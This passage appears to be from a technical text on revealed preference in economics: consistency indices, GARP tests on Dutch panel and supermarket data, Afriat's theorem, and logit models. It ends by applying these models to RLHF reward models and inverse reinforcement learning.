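Partly for this reason, most studies report the CCEI. Chen and colleagues computed several indices for the same 1,055 people and found an average rank correlation of 0.81 between the indices, so the choice of index may not matter much for comparing people.

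### Whether the choices could have failed

A CCEI of 0.9 means little unless we know what someone choosing at random would score on the same budgets. On the inconsistent shopper's two budgets, random choosers contradict themselves one time in nine, so their average CCEI would be at least 8/9, or 0.89, and a score of 0.9 would be unremarkable. It would be good in the 25-choice experiment of Choi and colleagues, where 25,000 simulated random choosers averaged 0.659 and all violated GARP.

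When one budget lies wholly inside the other, no choices can violate GARP, and this can happen even when prices change a lot. If the shopper had spent 30 the second time instead of 10, nothing he bought then would have been affordable the first time, so he could not have contradicted himself, even though the relative price of coffee had quadrupled. Echenique and colleagues note that incomes in household surveys usually vary much more than prices, so most budgets are nested. Supermarket records are better for detecting violations because prices change often while a household's grocery spending stays fairly steady.

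Bronars's comparison with random choosers gives strange results when there are many goods. Echenique and colleagues generated random purchases for their 494 households, and on average only three or four of the random households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones. By this standard the test had almost no power, yet most of the real households failed it. The random households probably passed because random spending shares across many brands average out to a nearly even split, and someone who always splits their spending evenly satisfies GARP. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor stand-in for irrational choice, but that a better one is hard to find because there are so many ways to be irrational.

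In 2023, Cherchye and coauthors proposed a test that uses the person's own spending habits as the benchmark. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the analyst keeps each budget the same but shuffles the person's spending shares across occasions thousands of times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled records have a higher CCEI than the real one, the analyst classifies the person as an approximate utility maximizer.

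The inconsistent shopper spent 20 percent of his money on coffee when it was cheap and 80 percent when it was expensive. If we swap the shares, he buys (8, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 8) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle would have cost 17 on the other occasion, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI rises from 0.8 to 1. Two purchases are far too few for a significant result, but with 20 or more, the test can detect whether a person's spending responds to prices in a way that a utility function could explain. The test can't assess a shopper who always divides her money equally, because shuffling equal shares changes nothing.

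### Consistency and wealth in a Dutch panel

Choi and colleagues propose consistency as a measure of how well people make decisions. They ran an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices. For each choice, the computer drew a budget line at random, and the participant divided points between two accounts at the line's exchange rate. The computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability, and the participant lost the points in the other. Participants were paid in euros for one choice drawn at random. The points in the two accounts are the two goods, like coffee and tea, and the analyst knows every budget exactly.

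The average CCEI was 0.881. About 23 percent of participants had no violations, and 45 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold that Varian once suggested but has no basis in the theory. On average, the largest consistent set contained 22.4 of a participant's 25 choices. The CCEI averaged 0.920 among people under 35 and 0.843 among people over 64, and it was also higher among those with more education and income.

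The panel also collects data on assets and debts, so Choi and colleagues could compare a household's wealth with the CCEI of the member who managed its finances. In their main sample of 517 households, a CCEI one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 percent more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation and family structure. Estimates from other specifications ranged from 15 to 19 percent. The estimate barely changed when they added controls for past income or used a more flexible formula for current income.

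This is a striking result for 25 abstract choices on a screen, but the sample is small, and with Varian's version of the index the relationship is significant only at the 10 percent level. It is also a correlation. People who take care over a tedious online task may also take care over their mortgage, and their wealth could come more from that care than from a stable ranking of outcomes.

### Supermarket purchases

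Echenique and colleagues used checkout records from four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped purchases by brand and by four-week period, partly so that stockpiling would not look like inconsistency. Although 80 percent of households violated GARP, the money pump index averaged only about 6 percent of spending, or $12.80 of a $213 monthly food budget. Few households had an index above 10 percent.

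They then asked whether errors in the prices alone could explain these violations. Their data had shelf prices, but some shoppers had used coupons, whose discounts had a standard deviation of about 1.1 cents per unit. Price errors that large could have produced any of the violations. They had to assume errors a fifth as large before they could reject rationality for about 5 percent of the violations. However, this failure to reject rationality is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period, and by construction it rejects too seldom.

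Neither study could compare the same person in both settings. Chen and colleagues made this comparison with a supermarket chain in southern China. They invited regular customers to a version of the two-account task with 22 choices, and 1,055 took part. They also had two years of each participant's meat and vegetable purchases, which they grouped by month.

The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, and random choosers scored much lower in both settings. But people's scores in the two settings were uncorrelated, and this held for all four indices that Chen and colleagues tried.

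The shuffling test classified 77 percent of the participants as approximate utility maximizers in the experiment but only 23 percent in the supermarket, even though average scores were nearly identical in both settings. So most shoppers' actual monthly purchases were not clearly more consistent than the same spending shares in a random order.

The supermarket scores seem noisy, but noise probably doesn't fully explain why they don't correlate with the experimental scores. Chen and colleagues had to construct each month's budget from average prices, and the same category of food could mean pork chops one month and mince the next. For customers with four years of records, scores from one pair of years had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.19 with scores from another. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, consistency in the two-account task had a correlation of 0.41 with consistency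 in a task about sharing money. If we take 0.15 and 0.4 as rough reliabilities for the supermarket and the experiment, a trait that fully determined both scores apart from noise would produce a correlation of about √(0.15 × 0.4), or 0.24, which should be easy to detect in a sample of 1,055 people.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view of Choi and colleagues that the experiment measures an ability that applies across many kinds of decision. The score could instead reflect a narrower skill that matters for wealth but hardly at all for groceries, since dividing points between risky accounts is more like managing savings than buying vegetables. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may have several dimensions, as psychologists came to believe about intelligence.

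### What a high score can mean

A high CCEI may mean that a person is close to maximizing a stable utility function. It may also mean that the budgets gave them little chance to be inconsistent, or that they followed a simple rule that happens to be consistent. Good experiments largely rule out the budget explanation. In the Dutch experiment, more than half of the participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5 percent of random choosers. The supermarket data rule it out less clearly, because the result depends on whether shoppers are compared with random choosers or with shuffled versions of their own choices.

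Simple rules are harder to rule out, because a better test of GARP does not help. Choi and colleagues point out that a participant who puts every point into the first account gets a perfect CCEI, since he maximizes the utility function u(x₁, x₂) = x₁. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the first was more expensive, he could have had the same chance of a larger prize by choosing the second. It is much easier to believe that he wanted to finish quickly than that he preferred the smaller prize. About 2.5 percent of participants chose the same end of the budget line almost every time.

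To detect such behavior, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. Someone who cares only about the amounts of money and their probabilities should be equally happy with either version, so the original and mirrored choices together should still be consistent. The average CCEI fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Some of the fall was inevitable, because adding choices can never raise the score, but it shows how much the score depends on what one assumes a sensible person could want.

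Chen and colleagues found signs of a subtler rule, which was to choose an option near the middle. When the two accounts had similar prices, 26 percent of the participants in their second experiment did this consistently. Of these, 45 percent did the same when they divided money between themselves and a stranger, compared with 20 percent of the others. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because people reacted in the same way to two similar screens. Another possible explanation is that the same people like both safety and fairness, each of which could lead them to the middle. Chen and colleagues also cite work by de Clippel and coauthors, who found that participants with consistent choices often relied on rules of thumb that mimic a utility function.

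If people choose by following a rule, the utility function that fits their choices describes the rule, as it did for the viewer who always plays the first title on an alphabetical list. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may choose consistently in a complex problem because they have simplified it, and that the revealed ranking may then differ from the true one.

A consistent ranking may not belong to the person whose name is on the record. Suppose a woman does her father's weekly shopping with his loyalty card and buys what she thinks he ought to eat. If she is careful, the account will have a CCEI of 1, but the ranking that explains it will be hers. Her father might have bought quite different things, perhaps less consistently. An experiment by Ariely and coauthors shows a related problem within a single person. Arbitrary numbers that participants saw beforehand influenced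 how much they would pay, but they then responded sensibly to differences in price and quality, so their choices were orderly even though the starting point had nothing to do with their tastes.

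## Constructing a utility from consistent choices

If a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, an analyst can write down a utility function that explains all of them. The function also assigns a utility to every bundle she never bought, so the analyst can use it to predict what she will buy at new prices. But many other functions explain the same purchases, and they may rank the bundles she never bought differently.

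### From Afriat's inequalities to a function

By Afriat's theorem, purchases that satisfy GARP have utility levels uₜ and positive multipliers λₜ that solve his inequalities. Dziewulski and colleagues use these numbers to define the utility of any bundle x:

U(x) = the minimum, over all occasions t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)

Each purchase sets an upper limit on the utility of x. The limit is the utility of the bundle she bought plus the extra cost of x at that day's prices, converted into utility at the rate λₜ. The utility of x is the lowest of these limits.

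This function explains her purchases because nothing she could afford had a higher utility than what she bought. Suppose she bought xₛ on occasion s. The ceiling from that occasion gives xₛ a utility of exactly uₛ, because the extra cost is zero. By Afriat's inequalities, every other ceiling for xₛ is at least uₛ, so U(xₛ) = uₛ. Anything else she could have afforded that day cost no more than xₛ, so its ceiling from occasion s, and therefore its utility, is at most uₛ. The function increases with the quantity of every good because all the prices and multipliers are positive, and it is concave because the minimum of linear functions is always concave.

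### Two utilities for the same purchases

Suppose a shopper buys six coffees and two teas when coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2, but buys two coffees and three teas when the prices are swapped.

| Prices of coffee and tea | Bought | Cost of (6, 2) | Cost of (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (6, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 3) | 14 | 7 |

The first bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the second, because she spent 10 on it when the second would have cost 8. On the second occasion she spent only 7 and could not have afforded the first bundle, so her purchases satisfy GARP. Afriat's inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 7λ₂. If we set both multipliers to 1 and u₁ to 0, then u₂ can be anything from −7 to −2. For a bundle of a coffees and b teas, the two extreme values give these functions:

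- With u₂ = −2, U(a, b) = min(a + 2b − 10, 2a + b − 9).
- With u₂ = −7, U(a, b) = min(a + 2b − 10, 2a + b − 14).

Both functions fit her purchases perfectly, but they disagree about two bundles she has never bought.

| Bundle | Utility if u₂ = −2 | Utility if u₂ = −7 |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2), bought | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3), bought | −2 | −7 |
| (2, 6), new | 1 | −4 |
| (8, 1), new | 0 | 0 |

The first function ranks (2, 6) above (8, 1), and the second ranks them the other way. As u₂ moves from its value in the first function to its value in the second, the order switches at −3. Her two purchases give no reason to prefer a value on one side of −3 over the other.

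Economists call a quantity identified if the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, and partially identified if they only narrow its possible values. The consumer's purchases identify how she ranks (6, 2) against (2, 3), but not how she ranks (2, 6) against (8, 1).

They don't identify the size of any difference in utility either. The gap between her two purchases is 2 in one function and 7 in the other, and even this range depends on our setting both multipliers to 1. In general, u₂ can be anything from −7λ₂ to −2λ₁, so we could make the gap as large or as small as we liked by changing the multipliers.

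The shape of these functions also depends largely on the formula. Both give ten coffees and no tea a utility of 0, the same as (6, 2), though nothing she has bought suggests she would give up tea altogether. Their indifference curves are straight segments with a kink. Dziewulski and colleagues cite results by Chiappori and Rochet and by Matzkin and Richter that if purchases satisfy SARP and the shopper never bought the same bundle at two different sets of prices, they fit a perfectly smooth utility function with a single best bundle in every budget. Her purchases meet both conditions, so smooth functions fit them as well as the kinked ones do.

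### Comparisons on which every fitting utility agrees

An analyst who doesn't want to pick one utility arbitrarily can look for comparisons on which all the utilities that fit the purchases agree. Chambers and Echenique found that every increasing, concave utility that fits the purchases ranks a bundle x above a bundle y exactly when x is a mixture of bundles that are all revealed at least as good as y, with at least one revealed strictly better. These preferences can be revealed directly or through a chain of comparisons, and a bundle with more of everything counts as better.

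For example, our shopper must prefer (4, 2.5) to (2, 3), though she has never bought (4, 2.5) and it contains less tea. It is halfway between (2, 3) and (6, 2), which she strictly prefers to (2, 3). A concave utility gives a mixture at least the average utility of its parts, and here that average is higher than the utility of (2, 3). Both functions above rank the bundles this way. The first gives (4, 2.5) a utility of −1 and (2, 3) a utility of −2, and the second gives them −3.5 and −7.

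Prices lead to the same conclusion. Suppose she buys (4, 2.5) at some new prices. If a coffee costs more than a quarter of the price of a tea, (2, 3) is cheaper, so she reveals that she prefers (4, 2.5). If a coffee costs a quarter of the price of a tea or less, (6, 2) costs no more than (4, 2.5). But she has already revealed that she strictly prefers (6, 2), which she bought for 10 when (4, 2.5) would have cost 9, so the new purchase would violate GARP. Therefore, at any prices where she could consistently buy (4, 2.5), she would reveal that she prefers it to (2, 3). Varian turned this kind of search for prices into a set of linear inequalities, and Chambers and Echenique prove that their condition gives the same answers.

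Varian also used revealed preference to forecast demand. Suppose coffee and tea both cost 1 and our shopper has 8 to spend. She can't consistently buy (7, 1), because she could afford (6, 2), which she has already revealed she strictly prefers to (7, 1). The same reasoning excludes any purchase with more than six coffees. Every other way of spending the 8 is consistent with her earlier purchases, so the forecast is at most six coffees. An analyst who used a single fitting utility would often get a more precise forecast, but the extra precision would come from the analyst's choice of function.

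### Learning the whole ranking

The two functions disagree about whether our shopper prefers (2, 6) or (8, 1), so observing her choice between these bundles would rule out one of the functions. Infinitely many other comparisons would remain open, however, and it is not obvious that collecting more choices would ever bring an analyst close to her full ranking.

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives three conditions under which this does happen. In the paper's model, an experimenter, Alice, shows a subject, Bob, one pair of options after another, and he chooses one from each pair. After each choice, Alice picks a ranking that fits all his choices so far. If Bob chooses according to a ranking that Alice considers possible, her rankings converge to his, no matter which fitting ranking she picks each time.

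1. The options form a mathematically well-behaved space, such as bundles of divisible goods or lotteries over a fixed set of prizes.
2. The rankings that Alice considers are locally strict and form a closed class. Locally strict means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. Closed means that if a sequence of rankings in the class converges, its limit is also in the class.
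3. The options in the experiment come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and Alice eventually asks about every pair of them.

Local strictness excludes complete indifference, as non-satiation does in Afriat's theorem.

Closedness is needed because a ranking can fit every choice so far and still be badly wrong about options Alice hasn't tested. Suppose the options are amounts of sugar from zero to one spoonful, and Bob always prefers more. Alice tests many amounts, but never zero. She could then pick a ranking in which zero is as good as a full spoonful, some amount smaller than any she has tested is worst, and every increase from there is an improvement. This ranking fits all of Bob's choices. As she tests smaller amounts, she can keep picking such rankings, moving the worst amount closer to zero each time. Her rankings then converge to one in which zero is exactly as good as every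 other amount, so she never learns that Bob likes it least. Chambers and colleagues show that, whatever Bob's ranking is, there are locally strict rankings that fit all his choices at every stage but converge to complete indifference.

Alice can avoid this if she knows in advance that some options are better than others. For bundles of goods, she only needs to assume that Bob prefers more of everything and that his ranking satisfies a weak form of transitivity. The limit of the rankings she picks may then violate full transitivity, even if each of those rankings is transitive. To guarantee a transitive limit, she can assume that an extra unit of any good adds at least some fixed amount of utility and at most some larger fixed amount.

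The third condition requires many questions. A hundred bundles make 4,950 pairs, and a hundred bundles are only a small fraction of the possible combinations of several goods. If Alice never asks about a whole range of bundles, Bob's other choices generally can't determine how he ranks them. A strong enough assumption can replace the missing questions. If Bob ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the prizes weighted by their probabilities, Alice can learn his whole ranking from comparisons within a small region of lotteries. But her conclusions about lotteries outside that region then depend on the assumption being true.

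In 1978, Andreu Mas-Colell proved a similar result for purchases at given prices. If a shopper's purchases cover a rich enough range of budgets and her demand doesn't respond too sharply to changes in income, the utilities an analyst constructs from Afriat's inequalities recover her ranking in the limit.

### Allowing for mistakes

If Bob sometimes makes mistakes, there may be no ranking that fits all his choices. Chambers and colleagues therefore have Alice pick the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. They prove that the probability that her ranking is close to Bob's approaches 1 as the number of choices grows, as long as the class of rankings is again closed and locally strict.

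This result depends on assumptions about Alice's questions and Bob's mistakes. Alice must draw the options independently at random, from a distribution that gives every region of the space some chance, and she must almost never draw a pair between which Bob is indifferent. For every other pair, Bob must be more likely than not to choose the option he prefers. His error rate can vary from pair to pair, and Alice doesn't need to know it.

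The number of choices Alice needs depends on how clearly they distinguish Bob's ranking from a wrong one. If he picks his preferred option 90 percent of the time, his choices favor it by 80 percentage points. If he picks it 51 percent of the time, they favor it by only 2 points, a fortieth as much. The bound that Chambers and colleagues derive depends on the square of this margin, so Alice may need 1,600 times as many choices in the second case. The bound applies only if the class of rankings is not too flexible. Its VC dimension, the largest number of questions for which the class can fit every possible pattern of answers, must be finite.

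Repeated observations average out random mistakes but not systematic ones. If Bob misreads a label and usually chooses the tea he likes less, the assumption fails for that pair, and asking him again will make Alice more confident of the wrong answer. A shop's records are also unlikely to satisfy the assumption about sampling, because the shop chooses what to stock and customers choose when to come in.

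### Recovering numbers as well as a ranking

Even if Alice's rankings converge to Bob's, the utilities she uses to represent them may not converge to anything useful. Suppose she has found his exact ranking and represents it by a utility u. She could also use u/2, u/3, u/4 and so on, since they all give the same ranking. But these functions converge to zero for every option, which represents complete indifference. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) construct a similar example in which the functions all have the same overall size but still converge to a constant function. They conclude that an analyst may fail to recover a utility from finite data even when it is unique up to a choice of scale.

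Their solution for choices under uncertainty is to use options that pay money. Suppose the payments range from 0 to 100 euros, and Alice fixes the scale by setting u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. If Bob is indifferent between 50 euros for certain and a 60 percent chance of 100 euros (and otherwise nothing), then u(50) must be 0.6. Suppose her rankings converge to Bob's but her estimates of u(50) converge to 0.7. In the limit, Bob would also have to be indifferent between 50 euros and a 70 percent chance of 100, which is impossible because he must prefer a 70 percent chance to a 60 percent chance.

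Chambers and colleagues extend this argument to bets whose payments depend on uncertain events, such as whether it rains. For a broad class of models, if Alice's rankings converge to Bob's, her utilities for money also converge to his. If Bob maximizes expected utility using his own estimate of the chance of rain, she can recover that estimate too.

In this setting, differences in utility have a meaning they lacked for bundles of coffee and tea. If u(50) is 0.6, the first 50 euros add more utility than the second 50. This difference describes the risks Bob would accept, but it doesn't show how much happier the money would make him.

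For bundles of goods, the paper uses a different scale. The utility of a bundle is the number c for which the person is indifferent between that bundle and c units of every good. Under the first of the two functions above, our shopper is indifferent between (6, 2) and about 3.3 units of each drink; under the second, the figure is about 4.7. Offering her a choice between (6, 2) and (4, 4) would therefore distinguish between the two functions. The scale is a convention, though, because measuring utility in bundles with twice as much tea as coffee would change the numbers and the differences between them, but not her ranking.

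Chambers and colleagues also show that Alice can recover this utility from noisy choices, under stricter assumptions than before. The probability that Bob chooses the option he prefers must now exceed one half by at least some margin that is the same for all pairs. This is less realistic, because people probably make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good, and may then choose almost at random. Alice must also sample every region at least in proportion to its size. Finally, either there must be a common limit on how quickly utility can change from one bundle to another, or preferences must be homothetic.

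If these conditions hold, the utility that agrees with the most choices converges to Bob's, but the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. For homothetic preferences, halving the bound on the error takes 256 times as many choices with two goods and about a trillion times as many with ten. These figures come from a worst-case guarantee for classes with a finite VC dimension, and an analyst may do much better in practice. Assuming a particular distribution for the noise can also give more precise estimates from the same choices.

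### Judging efficiency from past choices

Economists who evaluate a policy usually have only a few purchases per person, too few for estimates of anyone's utility to converge. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique show which conclusions about efficiency such data can support. They test whether another allocation could use no more of any good, give everyone a bundle that their past choices show to be at least as good, and give someone a bundle shown to be strictly better. These comparisons are the ones on which all utilities that fit the data agree. If such an allocation exists, the original one is inefficient for all increasing, concave utilities that fit the data. Otherwise, it is efficient for some of them.

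Suppose our shopper has a neighbor who once bought (2, 3) when coffee cost 1 and tea cost 5. He spent 17, and (6, 2) would have cost 16, so he strictly prefers (2, 3), while she strictly prefers (6, 2). An allocation that gives her (2, 3) and him (6, 2) is therefore inefficient, because both would gain from swapping. We can conclude this without knowing anything else about their utilities.

After the swap, she has (6, 2) and he has (2, 3). Their purchases don't show that any other division of the same goods would be better, so this allocation could be efficient, but only if at least one of them has a kinked indifference curve. If both curves were smooth, the prices would show how much each of them values a little more coffee. She would give up to half a tea per coffee, since coffee cost half as much as tea when she bought (6, 2). He would want only a fifth of a tea per coffee in return. Both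 would gain if he traded her a little coffee at a rate between the two. The data fit both kinked and smooth curves, and Chambers and Echenique call this lack of a unique utility perhaps the main limitation of their approach.

Two allocations can also pass the test separately even though they could not both be efficient. In an example from the paper, person A's choices are unknown. The first allocation gives A one unit of good 1 and person B four units of good 2. The second gives A one unit of good 2 and B four units of good 1. In each case, B would prefer to swap one unit with A. The first allocation can be efficient only if A prefers good 1, since otherwise the swap would help B without hurting A. Likewise, the second can be efficient only if A prefers good 2. A government that tested these policies one at a time could declare each possibly efficient, though no single set of preferences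 makes both efficient.

The same method can bound how inefficient an allocation is. In 1951 Gerard Debreu proposed measuring inefficiency by the smallest share of the total resources that could leave everyone as well off as they are now. A share of 0.9 means a better allocation could keep everyone's utility the same with 10 percent less of every resource. Calculating the share exactly requires knowing everyone's utility, but Chambers and Echenique derive bounds on the share from past choices. They also give a condition under which the data are not enough to establish that the winners from a policy could compensate the losers.

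All these results require each person's purchases to satisfy GARP. Most households in the supermarket study by Echenique, Lee and Shum violated it, though Chambers and Echenique argue that violations are relatively small in many settings.

The results also assume that each person's welfare is one of the utilities that fit their choices. Suppose the neighbor bought so much tea only because he wrongly believed it would cure his insomnia, and he would have been better off with (6, 2) than with (2, 3). A utility that measured his welfare would not fit his purchase, so the theorem does not cover it. The swap is still an improvement under every utility the theorem covers, but it makes him worse off.

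## Estimating a utility from noisy choices

People often choose differently from the same menu on different occasions. Suppose a viewer can play a video of a cooking lesson or a football match on each of 100 evenings, and she plays the cooking lesson on 75 of them. No ranking that places one video above the other fits all 100 choices. Economists who allow for noise treat the frequency as evidence by assuming that she chooses an option more often the more its utility exceeds that of the alternative. Chambers and colleagues could recover a ranking from noisy choices without knowing how the noise was distributed. To estimate how far apart the two videos are in utility, an analyst must assume a distribution, and the estimate depends on which one.

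### The random utility model

In a random utility model, the utility of option a on a particular occasion is U(a) = v(a) + ε(a), where v(a) is fixed and ε(a) is noise. The person chooses the option with the highest total. The noise may represent passing moods, slips of the finger, or features of the options that the analyst can't see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the same mathematics to a population, where the noise varies between people and the analyst sees what share of them chooses each option.

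To turn utilities into probabilities, analysts usually assume that the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, so each falls below z with probability F(z) = exp(−exp(−z)). They choose this distribution mainly because it gives a simple formula for the probability of choosing an option A.

1. Suppose the noise for A equals z. The person chooses A if every other option a has noise below z + v(A) − v(a).
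2. Because the noise terms are independent, the probability of this is the product of F(z + v(A) − v(a)) over all the other options.
3. To average over z, we multiply by the Gumbel density, exp(−z) exp(−exp(−z)), and integrate. The exponentials combine into exp(−z) exp(−S exp(−z)), where S is the sum of exp(v(a) − v(A)) over the whole menu, including A.
4. Substituting t = exp(−z) gives the integral of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S.

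The probability of choosing A is therefore exp(v(A)) divided by the sum of exp(v(a)) over the menu. Economists call this the logit model. With two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + exp(v(B) − v(A))). If the noise is s times as large, we replace every v(a) with v(a)/s.

### Where the size of the gap comes from

The viewer chose cooking over football 75 percent of the time, so the odds were 3 to 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of choosing cooking (A) over football (B) equal exp((v(A) − v(B))/s), where v is utility and s is the noise scale. The gap in utility is therefore s × ln 3, which is about 1.10 if s is 1 and about 2.20 if s is 2. Both versions predict the same choice probabilities, so observing more evenings could not show which is right. Analysts usually set s to 1 by convention.

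The gap also depends on the shape of the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model. If each noise term has a standard deviation of 1, the gap is about 0.95 with normal noise and 0.86 with Gumbel noise.

A logit analyst can still compare the sizes of two utility gaps. Suppose the viewer also chooses football over the news 90 percent of the time. The odds are then 9 to 1, and since ln 9 is twice ln 3, the second gap is twice the first at any noise scale. This is more than Afriat's inequalities could establish about coffee and tea, but it requires the noise to be equally large for both pairs. If the choice between football and the news is only half as noisy, the two gaps are equal.

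The analyst could try to check the shape of the noise by observing the viewer's choices between a third pair, cooking and the news. Given the first two percentages, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will choose cooking 96.4 percent of the time, and the model with normal noise predicts 97.5 percent. It would take more than a thousand choices to distinguish the two models, and her tastes might change before she had made that many.

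If she had played the cooking lesson on all 100 evenings, no finite gap would fit best, because a larger gap would always fit slightly better. Under this model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference. A careful person with a slight preference for cooking may therefore appear to care more about it than a careless person who loves it. The 75 percent could also mean that one viewer's mood varies, that her remote control is unreliable, or that three-quarters of the people who use the account always want cooking. These explanations have different implications for welfare, but the formula gives the same gap for all of them.

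### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the logit model, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing A and B depends only on v(A), v(B) and s. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the viewer chooses cooking three times as often as football when those are the only options, the model implies that she will still do so when the service adds a news report. The property lets an analyst combine choices from different menus, but people's choices often violate it.

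*Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) describes a well-known violation, the compromise effect. Offered a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 and an excellent one for $20, people tend to choose the good one. Offered the good one for $15, the excellent one for $20 and an outstanding one for $25, they are more likely to choose the excellent one. Suppose that on each menu 50 percent of people choose the middle product and 25 percent choose each of the others. The good product is then chosen twice as often as the excellent one on the first menu and half as often on the second. A logit model fitted to the first menu would estimate the good product's utility as 0.69 higher than the excellent one's, while one fitted to the second would estimate it as 0.69 lower.

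A random utility model with a different noise distribution can fit these shares, but only by assuming odd tastes. The good product sells better on the first menu than on the second, so some people must choose it over the excellent product on the first menu but choose the outstanding product on the second. They would have to like the outstanding product best, the good one next and the excellent one least, even though the excellent one lies between the other two in both price and quality. It is more plausible that people's preferences depend on the menu.

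Such behavior can still be easy to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues consider someone who always takes the middle one of three options along a scale, such as price or spiciness. They show that an analyst who chooses the menus can learn to predict all this person's choices among n options with a number of questions roughly proportional to n log n. Sorting the options by comparing pairs takes about as many. The analyst learns the order of the options along the scale, though not which end is which. This order is not a ranking by preference, so accurate predictions don't require a utility function.

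### Reward models

Chatbot developers use the Bradley-Terry model to learn which answers people prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such judgments to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical reward. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards.

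Developers train the reward model by searching for rewards that make the recorded judgments as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the chosen answer has a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1, the formula gives the judgment a probability of 73 percent, and training widens the gap unless other judgments favor a smaller one. The noise scale is again a convention. When developers adjust the language model, they usually weigh the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Doubling the noise scale would double all the rewards, which has the same effect as halving the penalty.

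Developers usually pool judgments from many people. Suppose three out of four raters always prefer a short answer and the fourth always prefers a long one. The reward model will give the short answer an advantage of about 1.10, the same as if a single rater had chosen it three times out of four. This reward doesn't describe any of the four raters, because each has a consistent preference.

Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an inference culture in economics, which tries to recover preferences and other causes of behavior from data, with a control culture in reinforcement learning, which tries to find good actions. An engineer may be satisfied with a reward model that matches nobody's utility if people like the resulting chatbot, but such a model is not enough for someone who wants to know what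 a particular person wants.

### Judging for someone else

A viewer who chooses a video has to watch what she picks, but a paid rater who compares two chatbot answers usually gets the same pay whichever he picks. Someone else will use the chatbot. In the Dutch experiment of Choi and colleagues, by contrast, one of each participant's choices determined how much money they received, so a careless choice could reduce their payment.

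The rater also follows instructions. If the guidelines tell him to prefer polite answers that he finds tiresome, and he does his job well, the reward model learns the employer's standard, or perhaps his guess at what users would like. Similarly, Benavoli and colleagues explain their model mainly through an employee of an online shop who decides whether to refund a customer. The outcomes are the shop's cash flow and whether the decision follows its returns policy. An analyst who fitted a utility to the employee's decisions would learn about the shop's interests, but hardly anything about what the employee personally wants.

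The ratings can still be useful, since a rater who knows medicine may judge an answer about a drug better than the patient who asked for it. But inferring welfare from choices is uncertain even when people choose for themselves, and inferring a user's welfare from a rater's choices also requires the rater to know what is good for the user and have a reason to report it. The ratings also depend on the language model that developers are training, because it writes both of the answers the rater compares.

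### Inferring a reward from a sequence of actions

Many choices matter mainly because of what they make possible later. Suppose a woman walks past a nearby café every morning to reach another one farther away. Her whole walk suggests that she likes the farther one better, though any single step reveals little. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an analyst infers a reward function from such sequences of choices. The analyst needs to know the possible situations (called states), the actions available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. The reward function gives a number to each state, or to each action in a state, and the person cares about the total, with later rewards usually counting for less.

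The simplest methods assume that she always acts optimally. In the version Krishnamurthy presents, the rewards must satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which require that departing from her usual action for one step never improves her expected total reward. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, just as a constant utility function rationalizes any purchases, so the analyst must rule it out by assumption.

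Other methods allow for noise by assuming that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational. This is the logit model with Q in place of v, and the size of the inferred rewards again depends on the assumed noise scale.

### Afriat's test as inverse reinforcement learning

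Krishnamurthy proposes applying Afriat's theorem to IRL problems. His main example is a drone whose operators want to know whether an enemy radar is adapting its measurements to maximize some utility. The drone's maneuvers serve as prices, the radar's precision in measuring different aspects of the drone's motion serves as quantities, and a limit on the radar's tracking precision serves as the budget. The operators vary the maneuvers, record the radar's responses, and test whether the data satisfy GARP.

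The operators first check whether any utility fits the responses, whereas classical IRL assumes that one does. Classical IRL also takes the data as given, but here the operators can choose the maneuvers. If a utility fits, the operators get a set of utilities and a set of possible responses to each new maneuver. Krishnamurthy argues that a single best estimate, such as one from least squares, is not useful here, because any increasing transformation of a utility fits equally well.

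When the operators measure the responses with error, a true maximizer may fail the test. Krishnamurthy's solution finds the smallest number T that makes Afriat's inequalities solvable when added to every cost difference. For the shopper who contradicted himself by buying (2, 4) and then (4, 2), both cost differences are −2, so T is 2. The analyst then simulates measurement errors and calculates the largest cost difference they would create on their own. If that difference reaches T in fewer than 5 percent of the simulations, the analyst rejects utility maximization.

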